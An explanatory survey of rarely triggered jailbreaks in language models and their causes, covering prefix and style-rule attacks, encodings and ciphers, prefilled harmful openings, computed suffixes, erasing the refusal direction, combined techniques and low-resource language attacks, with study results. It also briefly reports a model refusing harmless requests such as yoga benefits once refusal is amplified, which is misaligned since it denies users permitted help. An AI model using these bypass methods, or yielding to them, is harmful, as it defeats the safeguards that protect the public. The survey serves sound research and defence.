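# Jailbreaks that work only under rare conditions, and how they are found and patched

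## What does it mean for a jailbreak to exploit a rare behaviour?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained or built it to refuse, such as helping with weapons or breaking into computers. The targets are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some jailbreaks work on almost any request, almost every time, but others work only under a condition that hardly any user meets, or only once in a great many attempts. A model with that sort of weakness can pass thousands of tests and be in public use for months before anyone sees it fail. A weakness that is present in a deployed model but has not yet shown up in testing or ordinary use is called a latent vulnerability.

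Rarity protects less than one might expect because deployed models handle so many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that affects one query in a billion would escape practically any test, yet occur about once a day at a billion queries a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write that large-scale use can make such events "eventual certainties".

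### How a model produces a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. If token i has score z(i), its probability is

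exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top scorers. Suppose the next token comes down to two candidates, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal scores 4.6 higher. At temperature 1 the answer comes up about once in 100 draws, and at temperature 0.5 about once in 10,000. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top token, so the refusal should win every time.

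In practice, results can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran the same harmful prompts five times on each of four open models at that setting. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts got different verdicts across the five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny arithmetic differences in the graphics chips and to noise in the AI judge that labelled the replies.

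A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which uses exponentials and so never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. At any temperature above 0, every possible reply therefore has some chance of being produced, including the worst ones. Many deployments discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some replies. It is still usually more useful to ask how often a model produces a forbidden reply, and after what input, than whether it can produce one.

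Training sets those probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then adjusts the model with worked examples and rewards for good responses. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It makes refusals more likely for requests like those in the training set, and generally leaves what the model learned in pretraining intact. How far this effect extends to other requests is less certain, because training optimises average behaviour and a very rare input has little effect on the average.

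A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that checks a model's incoming requests or outgoing responses and can block them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that its classifiers deliberately trigger on some requests that are probably benign, to leave a margin for error. A wider margin produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

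When a classifier screens a model's replies, a forbidden reply reaches the user only if the model produces it and the classifier misses it. If the model produces a forbidden reply once in 10,000 replies and the classifier misses one in 100 of those, one reply in a million gets through, provided the two failures are independent. They may well not be, because an input unusual enough to make the model fail can also make the classifier fail.

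### Rare triggers and rare outputs

Two hypothetical libraries, Ashby and Brook, each run a chatbot whose developer trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. Because of a gap in its training, Ashby's chatbot reveals the ending whenever the question is written as a rhyming Latin couplet, and never otherwise. One question in 10,000 is written that way. Brook's chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the ending in any reply, however the question is phrased.

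A failure's trigger condition is the property of an input or setting under which the failure appears. At Ashby the trigger, Latin verse, is rare, while at Brook the unwanted output itself is rare. Jones and colleagues distinguish the two cases by elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is 1 for a Latin couplet and 0 for everything else at Ashby, and 0.0001 for every prompt at Brook.

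| Chance of at least one spoiled ending | Ashby (rare trigger) | Brook (rare output) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 typical users ask once each | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One tester asks the same plain question 10,000 times | 0% | 63% |
| One tester asks once, in a Latin couplet | 100% | 0.01% |

A test built from typical questions won't reveal the difference between the two libraries, but an attacker can find it. Once somebody discovers the trick at Ashby and posts it online, everyone who reads the post can get every ending on the first try, and the old figure of one in 10,000 no longer applies. Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that are very rare in training can become common when someone picks them on purpose, and they give jailbreaks as the example.

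Brook relies on repeated tries rather than a trick. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 tries. The formula assumes that p stays fixed, so it does not describe an attacker who rewords the request after each refusal.

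Researchers have studied both cases almost in isolation. Wu and Hilton ran their models at temperature 0, where the input fully determines the output, so the only randomness was in which input the model received. Their "unwanted behaviour" was one particular token, which the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The models had one to four layers, which was tiny even by 2024 standards, and the 2026 follow-up by Parulekar and Liu still uses models of that size.

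Nguyen and colleagues tested for rare outputs by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. None succeeded with one reply per request. When they sampled 100 replies per request at temperature 0.8, a common default, an AI judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is found at least one success for 25 of the requests. A cruder check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found at least one for all 50, but some of those replies were incoherent or off topic. Even the count of 25 may be too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to wrongly count a reply as a success.

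Somewhat newer small models also respond inconsistently to the same prompt. Larsen gave each of 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times, across several temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. These percentages include changes from refusal to a hedged partial answer, so they don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers, and requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind. Still, the results make it hard to treat one reply as a fair sample of how a model handles a prompt, an assumption that *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds built into many safety benchmarks.

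The attack success rate, the usual headline number, can mean either the share of attempts or the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, the two figures can differ widely. If an attack tries each of 50 requests 100 times and each gets through exactly once, its success rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by requests.

Most real jailbreaks probably combine the two kinds of rarity. An odd phrasing might raise the probability of eliciting the behaviour from one in a million to one in 20, and an attacker who knows the phrasing then needs about 14 tries for an even chance of success.

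### The comparison with software bugs

Programmers have long dealt with failures that only occur on particular inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves for exactly one 32-bit number, so a tester trying such numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt of triggering the failure. Similarly, a latent vulnerability in a model has no effect until the model receives a particular input, and ordinary testing misses it. Programmers and AI developers also use the same terms for finding and fixing failures. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do, and a patch is any change to the model, its classifiers or its monitoring that someone makes to stop a known failure.

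The resemblance ends when the tester inspects the code. The number that triggers the failure appears in the program's source code as the condition on a branch, and standard tools can list the branches that tests have never run. A neural network has no such list, because it performs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every input, and whatever distinguishes a Latin couplet from a plain question is spread across its numerical weights. Years before chatbots, Pei and colleagues tested image classifiers, driving systems and malware detectors. They found that for most of these networks, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons (the network's individual computing units), so they proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run.

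In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to apply such counts to language models of the Llama 2 generation. Several versions were too slow to use, and storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. The versions that did run were useful for detecting jailbreaks, because jailbreak prompts activated neurons differently enough from normal prompts for a detector to distinguish them with about 94% accuracy. This helps testers recognise attacks that resemble known ones, but it doesn't show them which situations they still need to try.

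Testers also cannot try every input. The toy models in Wu and Hilton's study had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows roughly 5 × 10^93 different 20-token inputs. Ordinary programs also accept too many inputs to test them all, but their branches sort those inputs into a manageable number of groups, and testing one input from each group covers much of the program's behaviour. Nobody knows how to sort a language model's inputs in this way.

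Randomness makes the problem worse because failures are hard to reproduce. A conventional bug usually recurs when the tester repeats the input, but at Brook the same question fails once and then passes thousands of times. Anthropic notes in a footnote that conventional software isn't immune to vulnerabilities either, but that its vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

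### Backdoors, prompt injection and plain mistakes

A planted backdoor would look just like Ashby's chatbot from the outside, but someone with access to the training data or weights would have added its trigger deliberately, choosing a rare one so that nobody else would hit it. Ashby's Latin problem arose from training without anyone putting it there, and perhaps nobody will know its trigger until someone stumbles on it.

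Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in where the instruction comes from. Suppose a reader asks Brook's chatbot an innocent question about a novel, and the chatbot fetches the publisher's web page, which contains a hidden line telling AI systems to print the ending. The instruction comes from third-party data rather than from the reader, and it can work because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. An injected instruction may also contain a jailbreak, so the categories overlap.

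If the chatbot confidently names the wrong murderer, it has made an ordinary mistake, known as a hallucination. The mistake may be rare and harmful, but the model has not done anything its developer trained it to refuse.

It is less clear whether a jailbreak has to be intentional. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "jailbreaking" for prompts designed to bypass safeguards. For rare failures, it is more practical to count any input that produces the behaviour the model normally refuses, because a member of Ashby's classics society could trigger the failure by accident.

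### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how many forbidden behaviours they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range. The Latin couplet is narrow if it only gets Ashby's chatbot to give away endings, but universal if it also gets the chatbot to hand over borrowers' records and everything else it should withhold. How much a jailbreak unblocks doesn't determine how rare its trigger is, so even a universal jailbreak can depend on a trigger that no tester has thought of.

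Jailbreaks range along a continuum from narrow to universal. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks scores breadth by how many distinct tasks or targets the same technique works on, with a zero for a technique that works on a single software vulnerability. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that universal ones will probably be found eventually. The company was then disputing an order to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, so it had a reason to present narrow ones as normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose authors had no stake in that dispute, had similarly reported in February that attackers consistently develop new attacks that succeed against the most advanced models.

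## Why does safety training leave some conditions uncovered?

Developers train each new model to refuse known jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding others. Most explanations of this go back to *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried about 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all leading models at the time. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and they used both ideas to design new attacks.

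### Competing objectives

A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write an input that makes them conflict. In one attack, Wei and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, so that a refusal would read oddly after it. In another, they imposed style rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal.

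The researchers tested both on 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red teaming. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when told to begin with the agreeable opening, compared with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. The style rules worked on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed them. So the effect came from the content of the added instruction rather than from the extra text alone. The numbers are small, though (22% is seven requests), and Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests with the agreeable opening.

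Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, it looks roughly like this:

reward for good responses − β × (drift from the pretrained model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The weights β and γ are positive and help to keep the model fluent. They also penalise refusing wherever the pretrained model would almost never have refused. If that penalty is larger than the reward for refusing, complying scores higher under the formula. A bigger model trained on the same formula has the same trade-off, so size alone is not expected to remove this kind of failure.

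*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same tension in harmful prompts that break off partway, where an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's pretrained tendency to finish a text coherently. Training a model to refuse some kinds of broken-off prompt left it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining, and most of them look like ordinary requests. A model can therefore learn an ability in pretraining, such as reading an obscure code, that its safety training never covered. When a harmful request arrives in that code, the model understands it and complies because nothing prompts a refusal. The Latin couplets at Ashby would be a failure of this type.

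Wei and colleagues showed this with a common way of encoding text. Harmful requests written in the encoding worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo they worked 3% of the time, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, largely because the model couldn't read the input, so it was safe only because it was less capable. Larger models are therefore expected to do worse on this kind of failure than on competing objectives, because safety training has to cover each new ability. If a developer adds abilities faster than safety training covers them, the number of gaps grows.

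The researchers could not see any of these models' training data, so they inferred that the encoded requests lay outside it. Their explanation also risks being circular. If "outside the safety training" just means that the model failed to refuse, the hypothesis fits every jailbreak after the fact but can't predict new ones. It becomes testable when someone identifies the weak spot in advance, as the researchers did when they used the hypothesis to design attacks.

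### What has happened as models grew

The part of the prediction about abilities has held up. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced gibberish when asked to converse in an invented cipher, but Gemini 3 and the GPT-5 series can do it, which makes a new kind of attack possible.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the same trend at Anthropic. They tested five Claude models on multiple-choice biology and other science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. Because the questions were stand-ins for harmful ones, this result shows only that abilities extend to strange inputs. Mismatched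 generalisation also requires that the safeguards don't extend as far. When the team sent 25 harmful biology prompts through the jailbreaks, Anthropic's safeguard classifier caught most of the methods nearly every time, but some complex ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of cases.

The evidence on model size is more mixed for other attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI attackers imitate human red-teamers, using tactics such as role play and persuasion, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell steeply once the target outscored the attacker on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This is in some tension with the idea that size makes no difference to competing objectives. But the more capable models may also have had better safety training, and developers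 don't publish how much they do, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of capability. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their test scores would predict, which suggests that safety training matters a good deal.

The effect of model size seems to depend on the attack, and results are mixed for attacks that don't resemble conversation. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested suffixes computed from a model's own weights, which succeeded 33% of the time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% of the time on one with 32 billion. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary work on another model family that found the opposite. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were less robust than smaller ones when researchers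 planted short stray thoughts in their reasoning.

### Safety training that changes only the first few words

Both of Wei's explanations concern which inputs go uncovered, while another, also historical by now, concerns which part of the reply safety training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers wrote the first few words of a refusal for it. Evidently the pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening of the reply.

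To check whether it had, they compared the models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer. If the two models give token i the probabilities p(i) and q(i), a standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)),

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. This is what researchers mean by shallow safety training.

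The consequence follows from multiplying probabilities:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening).

Suppose training cuts the first factor to 1 in 10,000 and leaves the second at 0.9. Testers who send plain requests will see about one failure in 11,000 replies, but if anything supplies the opening, the chance of failure is 90%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of the requests. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

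This account also covers failures like Brook's, which need no special input. Each random draw has a small chance of producing a reply that doesn't start with a refusal, and the model then has little tendency to return to one. By varying the sampling settings, the team got harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. They then trained the model further on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals, mixed with harmless requests. Afterward, the success rate fell to 11.3% for varied sampling and from 42.1% to 2.8% for supplying five tokens. Computed suffixes still worked on 18.4% of the requests, about half as often as before, so shallowness explains at most part of their success.

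*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training mainly changes the opening of a response. When a training example contains a token to which the model gives probability p, training changes that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.05 before safety training, so this factor is 0.95. A few words into the apology, the next word might already have a probability of 0.95, so the factor is only 0.05 and training changes little. The formal proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models tested, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off near 0.5, so the argument holds only as a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive more of the training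 signal because they influence every later prediction.

If the model simply tends to continue whatever it has begun, the opening is not the only weak point. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, and two older open models carried on from it more than 75% of the time. Training on recovery from harmful openings, the remedy from 2024, helped less here than at the start of a reply:

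| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage partway through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 insertion points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

The figures are attack success rates for 50-token passages. Ordinary users can't edit a chatbot's reply halfway through, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about everyday risk.

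Other recent training methods also reach further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it answers, which moves most of the effect of training into that assessment. Shallowness therefore looks like a product of the usual training methods rather than a fixed limit. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described it as the normal state of current models. Outsiders can't compare the leading commercial models with versions that lack safety training, because they have no access to those versions.

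### A direction inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

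r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

The result is a direction in that space, now usually called the refusal direction. The team studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. Making the erasure permanent cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, but it requires access to the weights.

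Someone who can only send text may be able to get the same effect with an input. Arditi and colleagues tested one computed suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests normally produced activations strongly aligned with r, and they still did with a random suffix attached. With the attack suffix, the alignment was about as weak as for harmless requests. The parts of the network that contributed most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A rare phrasing might do this by accident, leaving the request intelligible but the refusal signal too weak. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one model can't show how common this is.

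Later work still uses this method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts r from two newer models to study what happens when a model must answer with one letter. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal is controlled by regions of directions, not just a single one, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions that are too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2, erasing any one of them turned at most 14.1% of refusals into non-refusals, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 turned 81.1%. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core but also have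 specialised parts. Adding any of the directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so a developer can't close gaps just by strengthening refusal without also refusing many harmless requests. The three models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A further revision distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found distinct directions for the two and concluded that a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers and hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a signal of harmfulness grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer, although it is clearly readable only at special marker tokens that the researchers inserted. In such cases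 safety training has covered recognising harm, but that recognition does not lead the model to refuse.

### Attacks that succeed in combination

Developers and testers often examine one technique at a time, but Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that their strongest attacks combined several. On GPT-4, their agreeable opening worked on 22% of the 32 requests, their style rules on 25% and their encoding on 34%. On Claude v1.3, the rates were 0%, 16% and 38%. One prompt that combined all three worked on 56% of the requests for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude v1.3.

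A fair comparison for the combined attack is trying the three attacks separately. If each succeeded on an unrelated set of requests, at least one would work on about 61% of requests for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. On GPT-4, the combined attack may therefore only have saved the attacker some tries. On Claude, it beat the separate attacks by about six requests out of 32, which hints that the attacks strengthen one another. Adding more techniques raised its success rates to 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

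Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this idea on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI trained to reason explicitly about safety before it answers. They hypothesised that safety training teaches a model to resist techniques individually but not in combination, so attacks it blocks one at a time succeed together. Their attack combined an educational framing, an expert role and an extra task in which the model rates its own output. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven harmful categories and judged the replies with automated criteria and human review.

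| Elements combined | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing alone | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Framing and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Framing and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

Shida and colleagues' main result is a rise in success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%, but their design supports it only weakly. They define the success rate as a share of responses, yet every rate in the comparison is a number of categories divided by seven, and they don't say how many of the ten prompts had to work for a category to count. With so few categories, an exact test gives about a 10% chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as one category against five. The framing was the only element they tested on its own. The self-rating task might have worked nearly as well alone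 as in combination, in which case the model would not have been blocking each element individually. Adding the expert role to the other two elements did not raise the success rate.

The authors think the extra tasks use up reasoning that the model would otherwise spend on safety. They didn't measure the reasoning or compare the self-rating with another task of equal difficulty, so this explanation is a guess.

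### Why testing one condition at a time misses combinations

The underlying worry doesn't depend on the weak experiment, because simple arithmetic also supports it. Suppose a tester has a list of 20 unusual conditions, such as verse, a rare file format or a distracting extra task. Testing each alone takes 20 tests, but testing every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190, and testing every triple takes 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140.

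A model can refuse harmful requests under every unusual condition tested alone, yet comply when any two are combined. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal score is above 5, a plain harmful request scores 10, and each unusual condition lowers the score by 3. The model refuses under any one condition, because the score is 7, but complies under any two, because the score falls to 4. A tester who tries 20 such conditions one at a time would find no jailbreaks, even though all 190 pairs are jailbreaks.

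In the opposite case, only one pair of conditions interacts, and a tester who picks a pair at random has a 1 in 190 chance of choosing it. If the failure needs three particular conditions, every test of one or two conditions passes, and a randomly chosen triple has a 1 in 1,140 chance of being the right one.

Each test also requires repeated queries, since a model may refuse a prompt many times before it complies. With 50 harmful requests and 100 replies to each, testing 20 conditions one at a time takes 100,000 replies, testing every pair takes 950,000, and testing every triple takes 5.7 million. That is feasible for a large developer, but real conditions vary in degree and form, and the tester's list is never complete. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, treats full coverage of its feature combinations as infeasible and searches for failures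 instead.

Engineers have a partial remedy, which *TestifAI* (2026) describes for neural networks in general. Each test combines several conditions, and the tester chooses the tests so that every pair of conditions appears in at least one. With 20 conditions and five per prompt, each condition has to be paired with 19 others, four at a time, so it must appear in at least five prompts. Covering all 190 pairs therefore takes at least 20 × 5 / 5 = 20 prompts. However, a jailbreak prompt with five odd features may be so garbled that the model can't follow it, and testers then learn nothing from its failure to comply about the ten pairs in that prompt.

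Some evidence suggests that real jailbreaks fall under conditions that safety training leaves uncovered. *RACC* (2026) measures how many combinations of safety-related concepts a set of test prompts activates inside a model. On one benchmark, adding jailbreaks raised one such measure by 26.78%, while adding a comparison set of prompts raised it by 13.22%.

### Which explanation fits which failure

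Mismatched generalisation best fits cases where a stronger model fails on an input that a weaker one can't interpret. Competing objectives fits cases where a plain-language request comes with an added instruction that conflicts with refusing. Shallow training accounts for failures that appear when the same prompt is run many times or when an attacker controls part of the reply. The refusal direction describes what happens inside the network when a refusal fails to form, and any of the other three causes could lead to that failure.

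Many jailbreaks fit more than one explanation. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes attacks written in verse mainly to mismatched generalisation and attacks written as stories mainly to competing objectives, but adds that both probably operate at once. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood, and the later studies have only partly explained them.

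When an obscure input gets through, it is unclear whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't refuse. More varied training examples would address the first problem, while the second calls for a stronger link between detection and refusal. For combinations, the results on gpt-oss-20b fit three explanations equally well: the reasoning was overloaded, several small reductions in the refusal signal added up, or the mixture was unfamiliar. The measurements of refusal directions come from open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

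## Which unusual conditions have exposed failures?

Safety training can only cover the kinds of input that developers think to include. Researchers have most closely studied four kinds that it rarely covers: languages with little text online, encoded text, tokens that barely occurred in training, and very long prompts. They have also found failures with prompts that break off partway, prompts that repeat one word many times, and inputs that activate rarely used expert modules, which are parts of a network that process only some tokens.

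### Languages with little text online

A low-resource language is one with little text to train on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sets the limit at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese fall below it. Large models still learn to follow instructions in many such languages, but developers do most of their safety training in English.

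In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Translation cost two US cents per 1,000 characters. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in the original English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. The equivalent share for four high-resource languages was 11%. Hmong and Guarani worked less often than Zulu, largely because GPT-4's replies to about two-thirds of the requests in those languages were too unclear to count either way.

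Plain translation has since stopped working on most commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. Its highest rate was 17.4%, in Zulu, or about eight requests. The models were already old when the study came out in May 2026.

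Small open models still refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues tested three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 70.3%, while Qwen 2.5 refused 28.8%. The study counted refusals, so some of the requests that weren't refused may have received useless answers.

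Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it without refusing. They computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, using the same subtraction of averages as Arditi and colleagues. They then scored requests in the other languages by how far they lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models still represented the difference. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose a model refuses at scores above 5, and harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones average 1 in both. The model would answer most of the harmful Yoruba requests, even though their scores are easy to distinguish from those of harmless ones.

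When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, many refusals came back. Some requests still got through, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

### When a jailbreak depends on the language

For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter sent 200 harmful requests in ten languages to six models, first plainly and then with two published jailbreaks. One adds rules against refusing and a computed suffix, and the other restates the request in formal logic. The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer for two of the models in three of the languages.

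| Model and language | Plain request | Rules and suffix | Formal logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, English | 4% | 15% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 6% | 5% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 8% | 82% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Turkish | 5% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Bengali | 1.5% | 13% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3% to 8% of plain requests across all ten languages, so language alone made little difference. Formal logic worked on 44% to 65% of requests, depending on the language. The success rate of the rules and suffix varied much more, from 5% in Turkish to 82% in Bengali.

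This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the other. On GPT-4o, a plain English request succeeds 4% of the time. Adding the rules and suffix in English raises that by 11 points, and switching the plain request to Bengali raises it by 4. If these effects were additive, the combination would succeed 4 + 11 + 4 = 19% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives about 27%, still far below the observed 82%. In Turkish, the jailbreak had no effect. The trigger condition is therefore the combination of Bengali and this jailbreak.

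How well the jailbreak works in each language also depends on the model. On Claude Sonnet 4 it worked far better in Turkish than in Bengali, the reverse of GPT-4o. Both patterns recurred on a second set of 520 requests, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the first set. A tester who tried plain requests in all ten languages, but this jailbreak only in English, would have seen unsafe rates of at most 15% on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4.

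The small open models showed a different reversal. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of plain requests in English and 50% in Telugu. Adding the rules and suffix raised those rates to 94.5% and 60%. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow a tricky prompt better in languages they handle well. That could explain Llama's results but not GPT-4o's in Bengali. Perhaps the developers of the commercial models trained against such jailbreaks mostly in English, though outsiders can't check. Some of the low rates may also make the models look safer than they are, because Atil and colleagues didn't count nonsensical replies as unsafe.

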